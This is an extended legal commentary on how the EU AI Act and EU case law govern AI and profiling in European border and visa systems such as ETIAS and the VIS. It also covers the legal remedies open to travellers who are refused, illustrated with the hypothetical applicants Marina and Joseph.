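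The other two exceptions also have limits. Police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and only in a country that has passed a law allowing it. Scanning all new arrivals because some may be trafficking victims would not meet the first condition. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. Vavoula thinks a police body should not qualify as independent. The Court of Justice's ruling in *Prokuratuur* (2021), a case about telephone records, supports her because it required the approving body to be independent of the investigation.

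The scope of the ban leaves a wider gap. The amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a publicly accessible space as a physical place open to an undetermined number of people, even if they must meet conditions to enter. An airport passport hall seems to fit, but Recital 19 states that such spaces should not include "prisons or border control". A recital only guides interpretation, but if courts follow this one, police at a border checkpoint need no exception because the ban does not apply there. The ban also covers only law enforcement, so it may not apply to immigration officers who scan faces to enforce entry rules rather than to prevent or investigate crimes. Vavoula is therefore right that the Act leaves room for facial recognition at borders, but this is due more to the ban's scope than to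 its exceptions.

### General bans

Vavoula writes that the Act prohibits no AI system in the field of migration. The Act has no ban specific to migration, but Brouwer, writing a day earlier in the same debate, found four general bans in Article 5 that could apply. One concerns live facial recognition. The others forbid building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras; sorting people by their biometrics to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation; and predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

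The ban on crime prediction could affect ETIAS. Brouwer concludes that a country may not refuse entry or a visa because an AI system predicts that someone is a threat, unless that person is already under suspicion. Recital 42 lists nationality and place of residence among the traits that cannot support such a prediction alone, and the ETIAS screening rules may use both. If an AI-based rule flagged Marina, the invented waitress from São Paulo, as a possible terrorist because of her age, city and job, it would come close to what Article 5 forbids. A government could reply that "security risk" is broader than crime and that an official makes the final assessment. The ban could matter for rules on overstaying only in countries where overstaying is a crime.

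Campaigners called for a much broader ban than Vavoula does. In *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*, the digital-rights group Access Now urged the Parliament to ban every system proven to cause irreversible harm to fundamental rights, including those used in migration and at borders. In her post, Vavoula calls for a ban only on emotion recognition and accepts classifying risk assessments of travellers as high-risk.

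### Leaving the high-risk category

Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk. The system must pose no significant risk of harm and meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepares an assessment. Vavoula thinks most AI systems in this field will probably escape high-risk status.

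Vavoula mentions the rule that a system which profiles people is always high-risk, but she does not weigh it. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. This covers practically every tool that scores an individual traveller's risk, and most lie detectors. The exemption is more likely to help providers of software that translates documents or sorts files. Such tools may well outnumber the others, so Vavoula's forecast could be right for most systems but wrong for those that affect applicants most.

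Some systems are hard to classify as high-risk or not. In *Algorithmic Accountability Through the "Human over the Loop"* (2024), Vavoula discusses the Multiple-Identity Detector, which looks for people registered under different identities. It stays high-risk if it counts as profiling, but its provider could exempt it if it only helps to identify people. Brouwer has a similar difficulty with software that recognises an asylum seeker's language, which she gives as an example of a high-risk tool and later includes among those that are not.

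The Parliament wanted providers to notify the authorities, with reasons, before using the exemption. Under the final Act, providers document their assessment, register the system and hand over the assessment if an authority asks for it. An authority can reclassify the system only if it first suspects a mistake.

Before supplying a high-risk system, providers must also check that it complies with the Act. For the migration uses in Annex III, they do this without an outside body. Vavoula thinks this gives them too much discretion. The reason given in Recital 125 is that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while AI poses different risks. The same self-check applies to AI in hiring, schools and welfare, so it is not a lower standard for foreigners. The rule is stricter for biometric identification and emotion recognition, where an outside body must assess the system if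 the provider has not applied official technical standards. For immigration authorities, that body is the public supervisor. These standards are late, which makes the stricter rule more important than Vavoula's post implies.

### The second pair of eyes

When a remote biometric system identifies someone, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 waives this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Recital 73 bases the rule on the "significant consequences" of a wrong match and the waiver on the "specificities" of these fields. Vavoula objects that the Act never explains these specificities, and that a wrong match in migration can lead to detention or deportation.

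Her objection is sound, because the same recital already addresses the obvious reason for a waiver, which is speed at a busy crossing. It states that the rule should not cause unnecessary delay and that an automatic log of the two checks can suffice. The waiver has two limits. It needs a basis in law, so a border authority cannot grant it to itself. The rule also covers only remote identification, which the Act defines as identification without the person's active involvement, so the waiver matters for cameras that scan a crowd but hardly at all for a traveller who places their fingers on a scanner.

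### The secret register

Providers must enter high-risk systems in an EU database. Most entries are public, but those for policing and migration go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries also omit how the system works, what data it uses and the summary of its fundamental-rights assessment. Vavoula sees this as a double standard and argues that people cannot challenge a system they don't know exists.

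The recitals give no reason for the secrecy. A government would probably argue that people could evade a system they understood. That could justify hiding the criteria, but hardly the fact that a country uses a certain kind of tool. It also doesn't explain why the closed section omits the rights assessment, since only officials can read that section. Those officials can demand the full documentation, and national equality bodies can request it through them, but an equality body first has to learn that the documentation exists.

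In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws and lower costs for business (Fathallah 2026, *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI*). A month later Vavoula criticised it in *Systemic Unfairness for Migrants, Asylum Seekers and Refugees in the Algorithmic Era* (2025), warning that providers who exempted their own systems would no longer have to register them.

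Parliament and Council did not accept that part. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, keeps the duty to register and calls it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It removes the provider's summary of why the system is exempt and the list of member states where it is available from the entry. Migration entries never had to include the summary, but they now lose the list of countries, so the register no longer shows where an exempted border system is in use.

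### Whether ETIAS is AI

All these rules apply only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If Frontex officials write the ETIAS screening rules by hand and a computer only applies them to filter applications, the filter is probably not AI. If software derives the rules from past data, that software is AI, whether or not the filter is.

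Vavoula's source for Frontex's denial that the rules involve AI is a 2022 article by Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska in the European Journal of Risk Regulation. The article's title nevertheless presents ETIAS as a case of "trustworthy artificial intelligence". Vavoula does not think the denial settles the matter. The laws on the databases use the word "algorithm" and never "AI", and she suggests the legislators wanted either to avoid a loaded term or to leave room for AI later.

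She also cites Article 111 of the Act as evidence, because it gives AI in the large-scale IT systems extra time to comply. This shows that the legislators expected some AI in the databases, but it doesn't show that the screening rules are AI. Annex III is better evidence of what they intended, because the three risks it lists as posed by travellers are the ones ETIAS screens for.

Vavoula also cites eu-LISA reports, which suggest that AI could find patterns in past data, propose changes to the risk indicators, mark applications as normal or suspicious, and help verify hits. She acknowledges that nobody outside knows how far this has gone. Brouwer wrote in 2024 that ETIAS did not yet involve AI, but she also assumed that the Act covers only machine learning, which is too narrow. The 2026 amendments add a list of AI technologies for certifying bodies, including expert systems, which reason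 from knowledge that people have encoded. *Will AI "Subtly" Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?*, an article in European Papers, already refers to the results of ETIAS and visa screening as "AI-generated recommendations".

In ETIAS, a tool that finds a pattern in old data would count as AI under the Act, but the filter that applies the finished rule to Marina might not. In that case, the Act's bans, human-oversight duties and right to an explanation would not cover the filter, even though the filter sends her file to an official. Data-protection law, the Charter and the safeguards in the ETIAS regulation would still protect her. Facial recognition in the EES is more clearly AI, since eu-LISA has stated that the system uses machine learning to match biometrics.

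### The delay and the statistics database

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. It did not change the deadline for the large-scale IT systems.

| What the Act covers | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 bans discussed here | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
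| High-risk systems for public authorities already in service when the duties start | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| AI in the large-scale IT systems, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

Some lawyers wanted a deeper reform in the opposite direction from Vavoula's. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem.

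Vavoula calls the 2030 deadline understandable, since the EU is still connecting the databases. It is also stricter than the Commission's original proposal, which would have left existing systems out of the Act. The databases get only five months longer to comply than older AI in other public authorities. The EES benefits most clearly, because it is already running.

ETIAS may not benefit from the extra time, which covers only AI that enters service before 2 August 2027, because the EU has postponed ETIAS indefinitely. If it opens in 2028 with new AI components, those components will have to comply from the start. The bans in Article 5 already apply to all the databases, because Article 111 exempts the bans from the delay. Brouwer overlooks this when she writes that the ban on live facial recognition will apply to the databases only in 2031.

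Vavoula's most original argument concerns the CRRS, the repository for statistics across the databases. Its data are anonymous, so data-protection law does not cover them and its supervisors have no authority over them. If AI searches these statistics for risky groups, it would not have to comply with the AI Act until the end of 2030. In *Algorithmic Accountability* she concludes that the CRRS will have no supervision until then and will become "a black site", but in her blog post she says only that this may happen.

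The cautious version is more accurate, because the EDPS supervises eu-LISA's handling of personal data, including how the agency anonymises it. If someone could re-identify people in the statistics, data-protection law would apply again. Vavoula herself reports that the Court of Justice, in its judgment on airline passenger data, allowed data-protection authorities to examine the criteria used for profiling. By the same logic, the EDPS could question a screening rule derived from the CRRS once Frontex applied it to travellers. It would see the finished rule, but not necessarily the analysis behind it.

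The gap could also outlast 2030. Vavoula argues that the CRRS must always count as high-risk because it assists profiling. But Article 6(3) refers to systems that perform profiling. Profiling requires personal data, and her argument about supervision assumes that the CRRS has none. Similarly, Annex III covers tools that assess the risk posed by a person, whereas the CRRS describes groups. A provider could therefore argue that the CRRS was never high-risk. To close the gap, regulators would have to treat the statistical tool and the screening rules as one system, or the Commission would have to add such tools to Annex III.

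## Whether refused travellers can contest an algorithm's part in the decision

The AI Act's border rules mainly bind the companies that build a system and the authorities that use it. Travellers usually learn of the system, if at all, from a refusal. In a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, Karaiskou and Vavoula examine what refused travellers can do. Vavoula had already raised the question in *(Discriminatory) Algorithmic Profiling and Ineffective Remedies* (2023). The 2026 article concludes that profiling in ETIAS and the revised VIS seems "highly incompatible" with the right to an effective remedy. ETIAS has not opened, and the VIS was not yet profiling applicants when Karaiskou and Vavoula wrote the article, so they had no real cases to study and relied on the laws and the refusal forms.

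### The available routes

Article 47 of the Charter guarantees people of any nationality a remedy before a court when an authority violates their rights under EU law. A refused traveller has four main routes.

| Route | Who handles it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Request for access, correction or erasure | For ETIAS, the Central Unit or the responsible National Unit; for visas, any member state | Reveals or corrects the data on file |
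| Data-protection complaint | The national data-protection authority, or the EDPS if the complaint concerns Frontex | Can end unlawful use of the data; the person can also go to court |
| Appeal | The courts or appeal bodies of the country that refused | Can overturn the refusal |
| Complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act | The national market surveillance authority | Can prompt a check of the AI system |

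Correcting data helps a traveller whose application matched a wrong record, such as someone else's entry ban, but it does little for a traveller flagged by a screening rule. If a rule flags Marina, the invented waitress from São Paulo, for her age, job and city, and those details are accurate, she has nothing to correct and has to challenge the refusal itself.

The ETIAS law lets a refused traveller appeal in the member state that refused her, under that state's procedural rules. She can also apply again, because an earlier refusal must not automatically lead to another. A new application costs €20, according to Rowland, far less than a lawyer in Lisbon would charge. But the system checks new applications against earlier refusals, and the same screening rule would still match her.

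National procedures can be complicated. In Belgium, according to the Constitutional Court's *Arrêt n° 162/2025* (2025), appeals against ETIAS refusals go to the country's immigration court. People who cannot get their data corrected may complain to a supervisory authority, ask a different court to stop the unlawful processing, or do both. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights association, argued that these data remedies were ineffective. The Constitutional Court rejected the argument, partly because it was really aimed at an older law that the association had not challenged.

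The AI Act adds little for now. Market surveillance authorities take complaints under Article 85 into account when supervising AI systems, but they do not decide the complainant's own case. Article 86 is more useful to an individual because it lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the authority that relied on a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

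The right to an explanation has several limits. It does not apply if a provider validly exempts its system from the high-risk category. EU or national law may restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent. It covers ETIAS screening only if that screening counts as AI, and AI in the databases may not have to comply until the end of 2030. De Gregorio and Demková, who compare remedies under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), warn that adding new remedies makes it less certain how people can access remedies and how those remedies work.

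### A central office for data requests

Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome the fact that ETIAS applicants may write to the Central Unit at Frontex to have their data corrected, whatever their destination. In the other databases, people have to ask national authorities. The ETIAS arrangement suits a system in which applicants enter their own data and make mistakes doing so. The unit must reply within 30 days and give written reasons if it refuses a correction.

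The two lawyers fear that the Central Unit will receive too many requests and pass them on to the National Units without considering them. Because the law makes both responsible, the lawyers propose guidelines that divide the work. They also doubt that applicants will be able to challenge the Central Unit's refusals easily. Article 64(4) requires it to explain "where relevant" how to bring an action or complaint, from which they infer that applicants will have to start again with a National Unit. Those two words are weak evidence for that, and the lawyers themselves explain that an applicant can complain to the EDPS and then go to the EU courts, because Frontex is an EU body.

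A more serious weakness is that a correction will often come after the refusal and help only with the next application. Karaiskou and Vavoula hope that the Central Unit could correct an error before it forwards an application to a National Unit, but the authorities normally have 96 hours to decide on an application and 30 days to answer a correction request.

### Rights that few people use

Experience with the VIS suggests that many applicants will never reach this stage. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed about 570 visa applicants, and only 11 per cent said they had learned from the application form how authorities would process their data. Between September 2011 and December 2015, people made only a few dozen requests to see their VIS data, and even fewer to correct or delete it.

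Karaiskou and Vavoula, who report these figures, acknowledge that the VIS was still being introduced at the time, but see a similar pattern in the SIS and Eurodac. Low use could also mean that few people had a reason to complain. Based on the interviews, ignorance is probably part of the explanation. The two lawyers suggest other reasons, including language barriers, a lack of specialised lawyers and fear that a request will count against a later application.

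The revised VIS rules require authorities to inform applicants in writing, in clear language, and to answer requests within a month. They also let authorities withhold from applicants data in the reasoned opinions that officials write when they check a hit. These opinions could be among the most useful evidence in an appeal, because they record how an official assessed the algorithm's result. If an authority also withholds its reason for refusing access, the applicant can exercise the right of access only through the data-protection authority.

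ETIAS may lack more basic safeguards. Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS* describes a progress report, published in March 2026, in which Frontex warned of a growing risk that ETIAS would lack its data-protection impact assessment and privacy notices. Frontex blamed legal uncertainty that the Commission had not resolved, although its guidance had been due in 2024.

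### What a refusal must explain

The Court of Justice requires authorities to give reasons specific enough for a person to understand a decision and choose whether to challenge it. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), the Netherlands had refused two people visas on a ground that covered threats to public policy, internal security and public health. The Court held that an authority must give the essence of its reasons as well as selecting a ground from a standard list.

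*Ligue des droits humains*, the 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, applies this duty to automated screening. Under paragraph 210, people must be able to understand how the screening criteria and the software that applies them work, because they need this to make an informed choice about going to court. The authority does not have to reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If the case goes to court, paragraph 211 requires that the judge be able to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision. The person concerned must also be able to examine them, except where there is a threat to State security.

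Karaiskou and Vavoula derive more detailed duties from these paragraphs. An authority would have to disclose that it used automated processing, explain the individual result, including the types of data involved, and give the reasoning of the official who reviewed that result. The duty to disclose follows almost directly, since nobody can understand how a program works without knowing that it was used. The duty to explain the individual result is less certain, and they write only that the judgment "seems to imply" it. People who apply to travel also have the right to an effective remedy, so the judgment's origin in police screening would not alone justify giving them weaker reasons.

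### Marina's ETIAS refusal

Suppose a Portuguese official refuses Marina after a screening-rule hit. She receives the refusal by email on a form from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/102* (2022). Article 38 of the ETIAS law, reproduced in the European Union's *Notification on the issue or refusal of a travel authorisation* (2020), requires the notice to state the grounds, the right to appeal and the time limit, and to give contact details for data-protection officials. The National Unit has to explain the appeal procedure in an official language of the applicant's country. This helps Marina because her country's official language, Portuguese, is also the language of the courts she would appeal to.

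Some grounds on the form are concrete, such as missing an interview, but others state only that the applicant poses a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. Karaiskou and Vavoula credit the Commission with improving on the visa form after *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* The ETIAS form has separate grounds for two kinds of SIS alert and for a negative opinion from another member state, and must name that state. It also has a free-text box where the official must give the facts and further reasoning.

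How much the box helps Marina depends on what the official writes in it. An official could write "The applicant's profile indicates an illegal immigration risk", which would tell her nothing useful. If the official wrote that she had shown no evidence of a job to return to, she could send the court her employment contract. The two lawyers rightly object that the law does not guarantee a reason this specific. But the Court's standard applies to whatever the official writes in the box, so a judge could annul a refusal that contained only a stock phrase. The lawyers therefore go too far in suggesting that a refusal based on a screening rule may be "incontestable". After an annulment, Marina would probably get a new decision, which might still be a refusal.

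A refused traveller may not realise that an algorithm flagged her. The law lists 18 kinds of information that the Central Unit must give the public, and profiling is not among them. A lawyer who knows the regulation will suspect a screening rule but cannot see what it contains. According to Statewatch, the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board has warned that city of residence can be a proxy for race, citing Detroit, where about 80 per cent of residents are African American. A refused applicant from Detroit could argue this effectively only if the court learned that the rule used city of residence.

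### Joseph's visa refusal

Joseph, an invented 26-year-old mechanic from Nairobi, applies for a French visa to attend his sister's wedding in Lyon. A VIS screening rule flags him, and the consulate refuses the visa. The standard form has 17 boxes, and Karaiskou and Vavoula identify four grounds that could conceal a profiling hit:

- a threat to public policy or internal security
- a threat to public health
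- a threat to a member state's international relations
- reasonable doubts about whether the applicant will leave before the visa expires

The official ticks the last ground. Joseph cannot tell whether the doubt came from his bank statements, his answers, the screening rule or some mixture. The EU did not adapt the form when it added profiling to the VIS, and the field for additional remarks does not appear to be mandatory. Joseph is therefore in a weaker position than Marina.

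The article says access to the courts in such cases appears "blocked", which is too strong. The Charter binds the consulate regardless of what its form requires, so Joseph could appeal on the ground that an unexplained tick does not give him the essence of the reasons. But he would have to start an appeal in France, from Kenya, before knowing whether an algorithm had affected his case.

### Better reasons and the risk of gaming

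Karaiskou and Vavoula propose different explanations for the two kinds of hit. After a match with a database, the refusal should name the database and, where its rules allow, the member state that entered the record, so that the applicant knows where to seek a correction. After a screening-rule hit, the refusal should explain the logic of the system and the particular hit in plain language, and list the facts and legal points the official considered. The remarks field on the visa form should also state whether automated processing played a part.

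They would let authorities explain a hit without disclosing the risk indicators behind it, but such an explanation will be difficult to give. If Marina learned from the refusal that her application resembled those of a group that often overstays, she would know an algorithm had profiled her but would have nothing specific to rebut. Learning the official's own findings would help her more.

The reason for this restraint is that applicants who know the rules can cheat. Karaiskou and Vavoula accept that publication could make the system easier to manipulate, since ETIAS applicants declare their own occupation, education and place of residence. If Marina knew that waitresses attracted hits, she could call herself a student, though she could not as easily change the age, sex and nationality in her passport. Even if the rules stay secret, a delay suggests a hit, because automatic approval takes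 only minutes.

Paragraphs 210 and 211 offer a reasonable compromise. The authority may keep the criteria secret while it handles the application, but a judge must be able to examine them later. Some applicants will learn a criterion through litigation, but the criteria are reviewed regularly, so that knowledge may soon be out of date.

Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI based automation*, are more optimistic about automated decisions in public administration. They argue that such systems can respect the rule of law if legislation sets out their capabilities in some detail and each decision explains the information and data behind it. Karaiskou and Vavoula ask for similar explanations, so the two pairs disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Using the free-text box well could bring ETIAS closer to what both pairs want, but it would not make the legislation less vague.

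### The state-security exception

Under paragraph 211, a threat to State security can justify keeping evidence from the applicant, but not from the judge. Karaiskou and Vavoula want courts to read the exception narrowly. They argue that courts should treat ETIAS and the VIS as administrative systems, even though both also serve security aims, because they rest mainly on the EU's powers over borders and visas. Profiling for terrorism might fall within the exception, but broader concerns about public security would not.

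This fits the general rule that courts interpret exceptions to rights strictly, but the Court of Justice has not defined State security in this context. In an afterword from December 2025, Vavoula cites *Tsakouridis* (2010), a case on expelling EU citizens, as an example of a narrow reading of "public security". The case only partly supports her, because the Court set a high threshold for expelling long-settled citizens but accepted that organised drug dealing could meet it.

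When Belgium's Constitutional Court discussed ETIAS's broad definition of security risk in its judgment, it observed that the European Court of Human Rights accepts less precise laws in matters of national security. If national courts see ETIAS as a matter of national security, they may also accept secret evidence more readily.

The Belgian court nevertheless doubted the definition enough to ask the Court of Justice whether it is too vague for a law that authorises the use of personal data. The Official Journal of the European Union published the question in March as *Case C-846/25, Ligue des droits humains* (2026). A stricter definition would give refused travellers a clearer allegation to answer. The question does not cover the refusal forms or the right of appeal, so the Court could settle it without deciding whether a refusal like Marina's gives enough reasons.

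### When the human review is only a formality

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. ETIAS and the VIS appear to fall outside this rule because an official makes every refusal. In *Will AI “Subtly” Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?*, Lorenzo Gugliotta and Abdullah Elbi argue that the rule should also apply when the official's involvement is meaningless. They warn that officials may question the system's recommendations less and less over time. Gugliotta worked for the Commission's migration department when the article appeared.

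In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it when deciding whether to grant credit. The argument for treating a screening-rule hit the same way is weaker, since a hit only sends the file to an official who must assess the applicant individually. The argument would be stronger if National Units hardly ever overruled a hit.

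Even then, the refusals would not automatically be unlawful, because the GDPR permits automated decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Marina would also still have to show that the official had not really reviewed her case. To do so, she would need the reasons and the file that Karaiskou and Vavoula want authorities to provide.

### Secrecy, contractors and supervisors

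Recital 27 of the AI Act describes fair AI as promoting equal access and avoiding discriminatory effects. In the same afterword, which she wrote for a Verfassungsblog debate on algorithmic fairness, Vavoula doubts that border authorities can achieve this while the law protects so much secrecy, including the non-public register of high-risk systems.

Vavoula's example is the British visa streaming tool, which the Home Office maintained only allocated applications and did not decide them. She believes the government withdrew it to avoid revealing how it worked. *When is a decision automated?* confirms that the full details remain unknown. Vavoula also takes up another contributor's proposal for fuller administrative files, which would record all the information that officials used or that could have affected the decision. If Marina appealed, such a file would ideally show the judge the screening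 rule, the hit and what the official did next.

In the afterword, Vavoula also criticises the growing role of private companies, which process visa applications and design and test new tools. She argues that this spreads responsibility and adds to the secrecy. If a contractor entered Joseph's occupation wrongly and the error caused a hit, he might never learn who made the mistake. The consulate would still be responsible for the refusal, so the contractor's involvement would mainly make the error harder to prove.

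Vavoula wants supervisory authorities to "get their hands dirty" by inspecting systems in use. They would follow the data from collection to decision, and then to the statistics that help build new algorithms. This is her best answer to the problem of travellers rarely using their individual rights, because inspectors do not have to wait for a traveller to suspect something. They could compare a sample of hits with the reasons officials gave.

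Such inspections need staff and technical expertise. Belgium divides supervision of ETIAS data among three bodies, and the Ligue des droits humains complained that the national law did not guarantee them enough resources. The Cour constitutionnelle replied that the articles in question did not deal with funding, and left the competent authorities to provide the money and expertise.
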